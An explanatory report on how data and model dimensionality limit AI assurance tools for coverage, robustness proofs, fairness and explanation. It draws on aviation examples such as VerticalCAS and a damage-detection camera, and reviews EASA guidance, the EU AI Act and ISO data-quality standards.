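# Why trustworthy-AI tools stop working as data and models grow higher-dimensional

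## What do trustworthy-AI tools do, and what does dimension mean here?

A trustworthy-AI tool is software, or a written procedure, that measures or proves a property people want to know about before they rely on an AI system. The property may be the quality of the data, the system's robustness (whether it performs as well when conditions change), its fairness, or how well people can explain its outputs. Engineers designed most of these tools for small tables of numbers, simple classifiers and modest neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. When the inputs, the operating conditions or the network gain dimensions, many of the tools give weaker answers or stop working. Much of the evidence comes from aviation and driving, where regulators ask developers for proof before a system goes into service.

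### The main families of tools

Dataset assessment tools take a dataset and a description of the conditions of use, and output either figures for how well the data match those conditions or a list of gaps. Few tools exist for exactly this job. In a two-year project for the European aviation regulator, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis tried the available tools on aviation tasks (MLEAP Consortium, *Machine Learning Application Approval*, final report, 2024). They mostly had to use general measures, such as entropy (how evenly data spread over their possible values) or the similarity between samples, and an expert had to interpret the results.

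Robustness proof tools take a trained network and a region of its input space, and return either a proof that the outputs stay within stated limits across that region or a counterexample. The more approximate methods sometimes return no verdict. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) shows a counterexample for a collision-avoidance network, in which an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more was followed by an order to reverse and descend at that rate. A property is local if it holds around one input and global if it holds over the whole input space. The MLEAP Consortium found that current tools can mostly verify local properties, with exceptions where the dimension is low enough.

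Explanation tools score how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output, usually for one input at a time. Fairness tools use a model's decisions and the groups the affected people belong to to measure differences in treatment or error rate between those groups. Runtime monitors check a system's inputs and outputs while it runs, and warn when an input lies outside the planned conditions or an output falls short of the specified performance.

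We can also sort the tools by method, which matters more for dimension. The MLEAP Consortium compared three approaches to robustness. Statistical methods scale, but only by sampling, while formal methods, which use mathematical proof, scale only locally. Empirical methods, such as field trials, need people to judge the results and give less confidence than the other two.

### Conditions of use, and data that match them

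Most of this depends on a statement of where the system will work, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) as a set of operating parameters with their ranges and distributions. The definition also covers dependencies, since one parameter's allowed range may depend on another's value. An ODD parameter is one variable in that description, such as rainfall or the altitude of another aircraft.

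Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that "operational design domain" (ODD) means different things in driving and aviation. In driving, it describes the operating conditions for the whole system. EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls those conditions the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the conditions of the AI component, which are described in finer detail.

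To count conditions, engineers cut each parameter's range into intervals, or bins. Each combination of one bin from every parameter is one cell of the ODD. Coverage is the share of required cells that contain at least one data point or test.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats completeness and representativeness as complementary ways for a dataset to match an ODD. Completeness means that the data include every relevant combination of conditions. EASA adds the word "sufficiently" and lets the project's own data requirements define what is sufficient. Representativeness means that conditions occur in the data in the proportions expected in use, which are called the target distribution.

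Suppose a driving system has a single ODD parameter, weather, with four bins, and its makers expect 70% dry roads, 20% rain, 6% fog and 4% snow. A dataset with one photograph of each is complete over weather, with 100% coverage, but it is not representative, because snow makes up 25% of the data and only 4% of the expected driving. A second dataset has 1,000 photographs, with 730 of dry roads, 208 of rain, 62 of fog and none of snow. Every proportion is within four percentage points of the expected one, but the dataset is incomplete because it leaves out snow.

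Completeness also depends on which parameters the description includes. If the engineers add time of day, with the bins day and night, the ODD has eight cells, and four photographs taken in daylight cover half of them. Snow is an edge case in EASA's terms because it is rare on one parameter. If night driving is also rare, snow at night is a corner case because it is rare on both.

The two properties conflict in practice. A model may need many examples of snow to learn about it, so developers add more than the target distribution contains. The MLEAP Consortium regards this trade-off as unavoidable and asks developers to document and justify how they balance the two. The definitions may still change. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026, and it covers a wider range of AI techniques.

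### Two aircraft systems

Collision avoidance is the standard test case in this field. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and issues advisories to climb or descend. Its intended successor is a family called ACAS X, in which ACAS Xa serves large crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu serves drones. The designers describe an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, that is, a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards or penalties. A computer then works out a score Q(s, a) for every advisory a in every state s, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score:

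a* = arg max Q(s, a)

The scores form a lookup table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the horizontal table of ACAS Xu, which has seven state variables and a grid of 120 million points. With five advisories at each point, it holds 600 million numbers and takes up over 2 GB, even after its designers reduced it by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues estimated that certified aircraft computers needed a version under 120 MB, so they trained a 2.4 MB neural network to approximate the table. Decision trees of up to 100 MB did worse, and picked a different advisory from the table's in over 6% of states. The table can also be compressed without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores its logic as a graph of yes-or-no tests.

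Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, released two simplified systems for research. HorizontalCAS is based on an early version of ACAS Xu, and VerticalCAS on an early version of ACAS Xa. VerticalCAS is therefore related to ACAS Xu but not derived from it, and it is smaller. Five variables describe its state: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute. The advisories are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, which *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) defines as an intruder coming within 100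 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

The table for VerticalCAS has 36.4 million states and takes up 1.22 GB. Julian and Kochenderfer replaced it with nine networks totaling 103 KB, which gave the correct advisory 94.9% of the time. Each network receives only three of the five variables, because the previous advisory determines which network to run and the 2019 version assumes that the intruder flies level.

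VerticalCAS is convenient because its table contains the right answer for every state on the grid. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, kept the intruder's vertical rate, which gives each network four inputs and 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 grid points. They ran the networks at every one of those points. Wherever a network disagreed with the table, they stored the table's advisory in a small supplementary table, which the system checks before using the network. They call the network and supplementary table together a safety net. This combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, but they did not check values between the points. They could also train on all the data without holding any back for testing, since the networks only have to reproduce a known table and are never given a case outside it.

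Detecting damage on aircraft from camera images is a much more ordinary use of machine learning. In the version that EASA describes, the system takes a digital image from an infrared camera and returns it with suspicious areas highlighted, plus the type and severity of any damage. A human inspector then decides whether the structure is sound, has damage within the allowed limits, or needs a closer look or a repair. The inspector may come to trust the system too much and check less carefully, and damage that everyone misses can grow to a critical size. The MLEAP Consortium worked with a system of this kind, for dents and lightning strikes, and set a target of 95% accuracy.

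A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Nobody has a table with the right answer for every such image, only photographs that people have labelled. The data are also unstructured. A given pixel may show a rivet in one picture and sky in the next, whereas each number in VerticalCAS belongs to a named column and always means the same thing.

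### Four things called dimension

People who say that a system is "high-dimensional" may have any of these in mind:

| Quantity | VerticalCAS | Damage camera, 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension: how many numbers make up one input | 5 (3 or 4 per network, since the previous advisory selects the network) | 150,528 |
| Number of ODD parameters | 5 | Depends on the description: lighting, distance, surface, type of damage and so on |
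| Intrinsic dimension: how many independent directions the data vary in | At most 5 | Unknown, probably far below 150,528 |
| Model size: how many weights the network has | 26,406 in the 2019 version | Commonly millions |

For VerticalCAS, the top two rows are the same. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, take the system's five state variables as its ODD, so a cell of the ODD is also a region of the input space. This was a choice, since Christensen and colleagues mention other descriptions of the same collision-avoidance task that include the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. For the camera, the two rows are entirely different. A dozen parameters might describe its working conditions well, but no formula converts "dent, low sun, three metres away" into a set of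 pixel values, and two photographs from that one cell can differ in every pixel.

Intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a dataset varies, can be much lower than the number of values in each image. If a technician photographs one panel from a fixed position and changes only the brightness of the lamp, each picture still has 150,528 numbers, but the set varies in one direction. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that common datasets of natural images have a very low intrinsic dimension compared with their number of pixels. They also found that networks learn data of lower intrinsic dimension more easily, which helps explain why image classifiers work at all. The estimate is less useful for listing the conditions a test should cover, because it doesn't identify what the directions represent and it describes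 only the images in the dataset, not images taken later through a scratched lens.

A network also turns each input into an internal list of numbers, its learned representation, and later layers work only from that list. In the same paper on ODD coverage, Stefani and colleagues caution that covering the input parameters does not guarantee covering the learned representation evenly, where quite different inputs may end up close together.

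The MLEAP Consortium uses a relative definition from statistics, in which data are high-dimensional when the number of variables approaches or exceeds the number of observations. By that standard, VerticalCAS is low-dimensional because it has five variables and millions of states. A collection of 100,000 damage photographs would be high-dimensional despite its size.

A method may cope with growth in one of these senses of dimension and fail with another. For example, running a network at every grid point takes roughly twice the work if the network is twice as large, which is tolerable, but a sixth variable with 40 values would take VerticalCAS from 36.5 million states to about 1.46 billion. Exact solvers such as Reluplex, an early proof tool for neural networks, struggle with larger networks. Christensen and colleagues say the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size.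 *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* rules out solvers of this type for vertical collision-avoidance networks with six layers of 45 units, which are tiny by current standards and have only a handful of inputs. Testing on a random sample avoids both problems because it only requires running the model, but it leaves nearly all of a large input space untested.

For VerticalCAS, engineers can list every cell of the ODD and compare the networks with the right answer at every grid point. Julian and Kochenderfer also proved that the networks' advisories would not lead to a near mid-air collision, provided both aircraft stay within stated acceleration limits. By contrast, the number of different images the damage camera could receive, at 256 levels per colour value, has more than 362,000 digits. How much of the evidence available for VerticalCAS can engineers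 get for the camera?

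## What do regulators and standards ask developers to show?

The second issue of EASA's concept paper sets out one list of objectives for all machine learning. The developers of VerticalCAS and of the damage camera both work from this list, but which objectives apply depends on how critical the system is. Each objective states what a developer has to achieve. For most objectives, EASA adds "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods a developer could use to meet them. Nearly all the paper's material on distributions and coverage is in these suggested methods, and the objectives themselves are much more general.

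| Objective | What the developer has to do | What EASA suggests as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the ODD parameters and trace them to the conditions for the whole system | Parameters based on industry standards, with attention to edge and corner cases |
| DA-04 | Write requirements for data quality, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of training and test data | Stated requirements for each type of data, such as accuracy, resolution, origin and quality of labels |
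| DM-07 | Verify the data against those requirements | Several possible methods, such as counting data points per cell or comparing distributions |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate | Test data covering the whole ODD, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" |
| LM-16 | Confirm that the checks on the trained model are complete | Performance results covering all pairs of ODD parameters, and stability results covering the whole ODD |

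### Defining the conditions and checking the data

DA-03 is easy to meet for VerticalCAS, because the encounter's state variables can serve as the parameters. It is harder for the camera, where EASA expects developers to describe the sensor as well as its surroundings, for example by brightness, contrast and vibration blur. EASA adds that some computer vision parameters will need a "semantic" definition, meaning a category such as weather conditions or time of year. Experts then review the list of parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them.

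Developers may also make the ODD narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates. If the camera performs badly in fog, they can exclude fog from the ODD, which makes the remaining conditions easier to cover. They must then make sure that nobody relies on the camera in fog, so DA-02, the objective on general requirements, includes monitoring for inputs outside the ODD.

Under DM-07, a developer has to compare the data with the conditions. One of EASA's examples of how to check completeness is to divide the input space into hypercubes (cubes with any number of dimensions, here cells of the ODD) and count the data points in each. The number of divisions depends on the "granularity required" for each parameter. EASA also accepts the MLEAP project's conclusion that experts mostly have to judge completeness case by case.

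For data to be representative, EASA wants it to be "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled" from the input space. The wording is awkward because uniform sampling would normally give every region an equal share, whereas the driving system in the earlier example needs far more data from dry roads than from snowy ones. The words in brackets presumably take priority, so the developer needs to know the right distribution. EASA calls the lack of reliable information about distributions one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness.

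Standard statistical tests can compare a dataset with a known distribution of altitude, time of day or image brightness. EASA warns that checking only these parameters "might be too shallow" for images, since nobody can codify every possible background. The agency mentions methods for high-dimensional data but does not choose one.

The test data must also be independent of the training data, which in safety-related applications means that the two share no data points. Ideally the test data come from the real world, but EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks trained to imitate another model. Their test data may come entirely from the model they imitate. VerticalCAS is one such network. The exception does not allow shared points, however, so a team that trains on the whole lookup table, as Christensen and colleagues did, would have to justify having no separate test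 set.

### What counts as complete testing

In LM-16, EASA asks the developer only to confirm that the checks on the trained model are complete. The suggested evidence includes a performance evaluation "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". EASA does not mention hypercubes or combinations of three or more parameters here.

Covering every pair of parameters takes far fewer tests than covering every cell. If the camera has ten ODD parameters with ten bins each, there are 10 billion cells. The 45 pairs of parameters have 100 bin combinations each, so only 4,500 combinations need covering, and a single photograph covers 45 of them. However, a model can pass every pair and still fail when three conditions occur together, such as low sun, wet paint and a scratched lens. EASA also does not define what counts as covering a pair. The calculation above assumes that every pair of bins needs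 a test, but LM-16 does not divide parameters into bins.

EASA asks for wider evidence of stability, covering the whole ODD, including edge and corner cases. A model is stable if small disturbances to its input, such as sensor noise, do not change its output too much. DM-08 also calls for test data that cover the whole ODD. So a developer who has covered all pairs has met the suggestion for performance under LM-16, but not the one for test data under DM-08.

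One objective does require a number. Under LM-04, developers should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the model's error can be in service than it was on the training data. The classic bound that EASA quotes is:

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The term d is the VC dimension, which measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit. It is a property of the model family, not a count of inputs or ODD parameters.

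With d = 10,000, N = 100,000 photographs and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.55. A camera that made no errors in training could therefore be wrong on 55% of images in service without contradicting the bound. To reduce the bound to 0.05, the developers would need more than 35 million photographs. Large image classifiers have a much higher d. EASA says that bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity, though these also need a lot of data, in the form of a large test set.

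These bounds also assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. A set of test photographs without snow gives no guarantee about performance in snow, however large the set is. EASA therefore treats the completeness and representativeness of the data as prerequisites for a bound.

### From guidance to aviation rules

The concept paper is guidance, though EASA can use it in an individual certification project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is a special condition, a set of requirements for designs that existing rules do not cover. It draws on the earlier guidance for systems that assist people.

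On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains "detailed specifications" for AI trustworthiness, along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA took comments until 10 March 2026. According to its terms of reference, the rulemaking builds on the second issue of the concept paper, so the main change is to the objectives' legal standing, as they would move from a discussion document into specifications. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

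In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides inviting comments on the proposal, Waller matches the ethics objectives to articles of the AI Act. Several objectives stay the same, while over-reliance on the system moves to the part on human factors.

The proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. It applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists what EASA left for later: reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI. The proposal therefore addresses AI like VerticalCAS and the damage camera, which both use supervised learning, but not a language model in the cockpit.

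In June 2026, EASA's proposed third issue of the concept paper extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may not be present during the operation. The concept paper and the rulemaking are at different stages, and the paper's wider scope does not change the scope of the rulemaking proposal.

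The rules were unfinished in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was also still to come.

### The AI Act and its missing standards

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test datasets for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. The datasets must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers have to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, which is the article's closest equivalent to an ODD. They can meet the requirements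 with a combination of datasets, so no single dataset has to be representative.

The article does not define "sufficiently". It also has no equivalent of EASA's ODD parameters, so there is no list of conditions against which to measure completeness.

Aircraft developers will mostly meet these requirements through aviation rules. Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA (2026) describes its task as applying the Act consistently with existing certification processes. The Act treats road vehicles similarly, through vehicle approval rules.

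According to the Council of the EU, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. The earlier date was for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one was for AI in products that already need safety approval. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the start depend on whether standards and other support were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Under the proposal, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the first group and by 2 August 2028 for the second.

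The Act contains little technical detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that lawmakers expected technical experts to supply it through standards and to update it as methods improve. Using the standards is voluntary, but a developer who follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal) can presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has been drafting these standards, including one on the quality and governance of datasets, but they were not ready when the Commission made its proposal. Until a harmonised standard defines a measure, a developer has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means and defend the decision.

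### What the international standards add

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS is a specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 gives a dataset a life cycle similar to that of a safety-related component. Developers derive the data requirements from the AI system's safety requirements, then design, collect, verify, validate and maintain the dataset. They also analyse how faults in the data, such as a missing condition or a wrong label, could lead to an unsafe output. This gives them a reason to treat a lack of photographs of children crossing at night as worse than a lack of photographs of empty car parks, even if both leave one cell empty.

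The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. It includes a set of data quality measures, requirements for managing data quality and a framework for the process. The measures include representativeness, diversity and balance. Each organisation selects the measures that suit its purpose and sets its own targets.

The completeness measures mostly count missing values, records or labels, which differs from what EASA means by completeness. A fully labelled set of damage photographs could score 100% even if a technician took every picture indoors under the same lamp. By EASA's definition, that set would be badly incomplete for a camera that also has to work outdoors.

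### Thresholds, bins and images

EASA's concept paper and Article 10 specify no minimum number of data points per cell, bin widths or acceptable distance from the target distribution. The ISO documents also leave these values to the developer. There is also no prescribed metric for unstructured data, so the developer of an image system must first choose what to measure.

Bin width alone can determine the coverage result. With the same ten camera parameters, a dataset of 100,000 photographs could cover all 1,024 cells if each parameter has two bins, but at most 0.001% of the 10 billion cells if each has ten. Both calculations follow EASA's hypercube example.

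The *AI Assessment Catalog*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS for people who develop or assess AI systems, addresses this problem. For low-dimensional inputs, it suggests checking a grid for empty cells. Where numbers aren't available, it allows qualitative reasoning. A developer would count the empty cells for VerticalCAS, but for the camera might argue in writing that its photographs show the relevant surfaces, lighting and damage.

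There are good reasons for this flexibility. EASA argues that evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system, and that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A threshold strict enough for collision avoidance would be excessive for software that sorts safety reports. Sensible bin widths vary even within one system, because a 100-foot difference in altitude matters a great deal when two aircraft are about to meet but hardly at all when they are 8,000 feet apart. If a regulator prescribed a metric for images today, developers might spend years optimising for a number that has little to do with safety.

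But the flexibility also lets developers choose how they are tested. Two companies could build the same camera from the same photographs and report 100% and 0.001% coverage, and an authority would have no common scale on which to compare them. EASA recognizes part of this risk and wants developers to determine the requirements for a technique before they choose it, to avoid "a posteriori justification or confirmation bias". Werner and colleagues note that EASA does not specify tools or processes, which leaves open how to achieve its objectives. Even a careful company may therefore pay for a large data collection without knowing whether the authority will accept it.

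Qualitative reasoning is also limited because experts can only argue about conditions they have thought of. An empty cell in a grid can reveal a combination nobody had considered, but only if the combination's parameters are on the list.

The case for flexibility is much stronger for the bin widths themselves than for the procedure for setting them. EASA could let each project choose its own widths but require developers to fix and justify them before looking at the data. The experts who review the ODD parameters could review the bins at the same time. For VerticalCAS, this would remove most of the opportunity to choose bins that give a convenient answer. It would help less with the camera, because much of the difference between two photographs of a dent isn't described by ODD parameters and so has no bins.

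## Which kinds of data and models do today's tools cover?

Between 2022 and 2024, the MLEAP Consortium collected methods for checking datasets and models and tried them on three aviation tasks, which used tables, images and speech.

### Tables, images and speech

The collision-avoidance task used the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Seven variables describe each encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The tables have only nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, so the developers used a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, with the other five variables as inputs. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of values the tables cover.

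For damage detection, an Airbus project supplied 3,659 images containing 1,225 dents, but only 28 images of lightning damage, showing 440 strikes in total. The operational design domain (ODD) was "all pictures of airframe structures in acceptable lighting and blur conditions", with no range specified for lighting or blur. The system has to work indoors and outdoors, including at night, but the images weren't tagged as indoor or outdoor.

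The third task was to transcribe radio exchanges between air traffic controllers and pilots, with a word error rate of 10%. The data included 114.8 hours of annotated recordings, in English with French and Chinese accents. All came from normal operations, so a model that does well on them could still struggle with an emergency call.

The Consortium classified collision avoidance as low-dimensional and the other two tasks as high-dimensional. For speech, it based the classification on the volume of data and the complexity of the models, which are different from the number of values in one input.

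### From 80 references to nine methods

The Consortium reviewed more than 80 references to find methods for assessing completeness and representativeness. It put about 20 methods into a "selection grid", which lists the types of data each can take and the part of development it relates to, such as labelling or sampling. It rejected, among others, one text method because the project had no text task, and three techniques for handling many dimensions because their benefit for representativeness was unclear.

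The team tried methods on small practice datasets first, then on larger ones it knew well, and finally on the aviation tasks. The larger image dataset came from a farm robotics competition and showed crops and weeds. At the end, the Consortium rated nine methods by the data they can take, with a dividing line at 50 dimensions:

| Method | What it does | Data it can take | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
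| Uncovered patterns | Lists combinations of values that are missing | Tables | Up to 50 |
| Completeness ratios | Divide what is present by what is required | Tables and time series; images and speech only through added descriptions | Up to 50 |
| Sample similarity | Compares two datasets, such as training and test data | Tables; text, images and speech only as learned representations | Up to 50; above that, only under conditions |
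| Cleanlab (software) | Flags outliers, near-duplicates and suspect labels | Labelled tables, text, images and audio | Any |
| BSA checklist | Guides experts in comparing groups in the data with outside figures | Any | Any |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Reduces the data to a few directions that people can plot | Mainly numerical variables | Over 50 |
| Entropy | Measures how evenly values are spread | Images and text; speech unconfirmed | Over 50 |
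| Learned feature space | Checks where examples fall among a trained model's classes | Text, images and speech, for classification | Over 50 |
| Neuron coverage | Records which units of a neural network the data activate | Any data that a neural network can process | Depends on the network |

These ratings show where a method can run, but not that it measures completeness there. The two methods that most directly count what is missing, uncovered patterns and completeness ratios, are limited to 50 dimensions. The Consortium describes uncovered patterns as the only exhaustive method it found. Methods that accept raw images mostly measure something other than completeness. For example, a set of photographs taken in one hangar could have high entropy because its pixel values are well spread, even though it contains no outdoor scenes. PCA can also process images, but the Consortium notes that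 it then works as a form of image compression.

The Consortium would have preferred to organize its table by completeness and representativeness, and it considers being able to do so a sign that the field has matured. But it identified more than 15 factors that affect these two properties, such as the type of model and the required performance, and no method it tested could isolate the effect of even a few of them.

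The Consortium considers classification reasonably well covered and transcription much less so. Its experiments with learned representations of speech gave no useful results. It dismissed few methods outright but found none sufficient on its own.

The Consortium also found little or no research on completeness or representativeness in high-dimensional data. A draft of the ISO/IEC 5259 standard on data quality measures used single features, such as skin tone or postal code, as examples. Some papers used these terms but dealt with other problems. In one comparison of feature selection methods, "representative" features were those that best separated the classes, which is unrelated to how often a condition occurs in service.

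This survey dates from May 2024, so it omits later work such as Stefani and colleagues' research on ODD coverage, although they tested only on VerticalCAS.

### What the tools assume

The method based on uncovered patterns requires data with named columns. Suppose a table describes each damage photograph by place (indoors or outdoors), time (day or night) and damage (dent or lightning strike). If no photographs were taken outdoors at night, two of the eight combinations are missing, one for each type of damage. The method reports them as a single gap, "outdoors, night", so the developers know what to photograph next.

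Without those descriptions, the only columns are the 150,528 colour values of each image. The red, green and blue values of the top left pixel alone have 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations, and 100,000 photographs would leave at least 99.4% of these unused. The method could correctly report that no photograph has a top left pixel with red 200, green 13 and blue 77, but photographing more aircraft until one matched would not make the dataset any better for finding dents.

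Completeness ratios can work for images and speech if developers restore the columns by tagging each item. For the Airbus images, someone would first have to identify which were taken outdoors.

Fairness libraries such as AIF360 and Fairlearn similarly need to know which group each person belongs to. Kaye and Dixon (2023) point out in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, that some data protection rules restrict the collection of attributes like race and age, which developers need to measure differences between groups.

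Other methods depend on a fixed list of correct answers. The learned feature space method uses the activity of a network's units to locate each class, then counts how many examples lie near the middle of a class or near a boundary with another. It also checks that all classes are equally common. The Consortium warns that this check introduces a bias, since the classes may be far from equally common when the system is in use.

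Transcription has no such list of classes, because people can say an unlimited number of sentences. Developers usually measure the word error rate instead, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This measure counts every error equally, whether it is in a greeting or an altitude. If a system hears "Lufthansa four five six descend flight level one two zero" and writes "three" for "two", it has made one error in ten words and just meets the 10% target, but the transcript gives an altitude 1,000 feet too high.

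When it is impossible to list every acceptable answer in advance, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues suggest judging the outputs afterwards, using human annotators or automated measures (*MLEAP* executive summary). Human judgement makes more tasks testable, but it is slow and annotators may disagree.

A tool's scope also depends on how much access it needs to the model. Neuron coverage requires full access to the network's internal activity. Many robustness tests need gradients, which show how a small change to each input value would change the model's error. SHAP and LIME, two popular explanation methods, can work with any type of model because they only need its outputs for chosen inputs. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, includes some attacks that use gradients and others that use only outputs. If an airline buys a damage-detection camera from a supplier that keeps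 its network secret, the airline can use only the methods that rely on outputs alone.

Proof tools have stricter requirements for the model itself. The Consortium used one called Nnenum on the ACAS Xu networks. It divides a region of the input space into pieces and checks each piece separately. It requires inputs with few dimensions and linear layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. The ACAS Xu networks meet both conditions, but the transformer models that the Consortium compared for transcription do not, because their attention layers also multiply values computed from the input by one another. The Consortium considers the method fully applicable to ACAS Xu but hardly applicable to systems that fail these conditions.

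Sample similarity assumes that the distance between two inputs reflects how different their content is. Moving the camera slightly may change many pixel values in a picture of the same dent. Pictures of different dents in the same white paint may be almost identical, pixel by pixel. The Consortium therefore allows this method for images, text and speech only on learned representations. The result depends on the network that produced those representations. A network trained on everyday photographs may place two kinds of damage close together because it was never trained to distinguish them. The Consortium was also concerned that large collections of long recordings would take too long to process.

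### Toolkits that cover several properties

Some governments and companies have packaged many tools together. Singapore's AI Verify, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, combines a testing framework with software. Its technical tests cover classification models and regression models (which predict a number) that use tables or images. Language models have a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot. This split makes sense because a test that compares a prediction with a label is of little use for evaluating a paragraph of advice. Kaye and Dixon report that Singapore, in its catalogue of evaluations for generative AI, warns that methods for testing language models tend to be Western-centric. A language model could therefore pass the tests in American English and still work poorly for many of its users.

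France's Confiance.ai programme tried to cover the whole engineering process. It began in 2021 with state funding, and its 13 founding members included Airbus, Renault, Thales and several research institutes. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), the programme released a method for developing trustworthy AI with many open-source components. The components fall into nine groups, including data management, robustness, explanation and uncertainty measurement.

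IRT SystemX's examples are narrower than its claim that the method "can be applied to any business". Air Liquide used the programme's work to improve a system that counts gas bottles. It removed raindrops and snowflakes from the images and made night scenes look like day, so the existing model could process them without further training. The company reported precision above 98%. Thales applied the method to finding objects in aerial images, and Renault to checking welds on vehicle frames. Quality managers at Renault had been reluctant to use the system on critical welds even after others had shown it was feasible, so the partners evaluated its robustness, explanations and monitoring.

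These examples support the claim that the same process can help in different industries, but they don't show that each component works with every type of data. Air Liquide in effect made difficult images resemble those its model already handled. That is sensible for a camera in the rain, but it has no obvious equivalent for an unfamiliar accent or an emergency call. The partners left generative AI, including large language models, to later projects. The programme was due to end in late 2024, with a planned foundation to maintain the results.

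### When official guidance ignores a tool's limits

A tool's limits matter less if the people who choose it know about them. To examine how often public bodies lack this knowledge, Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 AI governance tools and related documents, ranging from questionnaires to software, from 13 national jurisdictions. Over 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found to be problematic for AI systems. Their case studies cover SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule.

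The four-fifths rule comes from US hiring guidelines issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if a company hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. In June 2023, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" and cautioned employers against relying on it alone.

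Developers have since written the 80% threshold into fairness software and used it outside hiring and outside the United States. The calculation runs on any table with groups and yes-or-no decisions, so the software gives no error when someone applies it to medical referrals, for example. But outside US hiring, the result lacks the legal reasoning that made 80% a useful warning.

Kaye and Dixon found references to SHAP, LIME or both in six tools from national governments, and recommendations of them in 12 items in an OECD catalogue. Both methods are easy to use and accept any model, but their explanations can be misleading because they approximate a complex model with a simpler one.

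The 38% figure includes documents that only mention one of the three measures, perhaps with a warning, so the share that give bad advice on them may be much lower. Most of the tools in the survey also concern fairness or explanation, so the figure has little bearing on proof tools or aviation data. Still, the review shows that a government's name on a tool is weak evidence that the tool suits a particular system.

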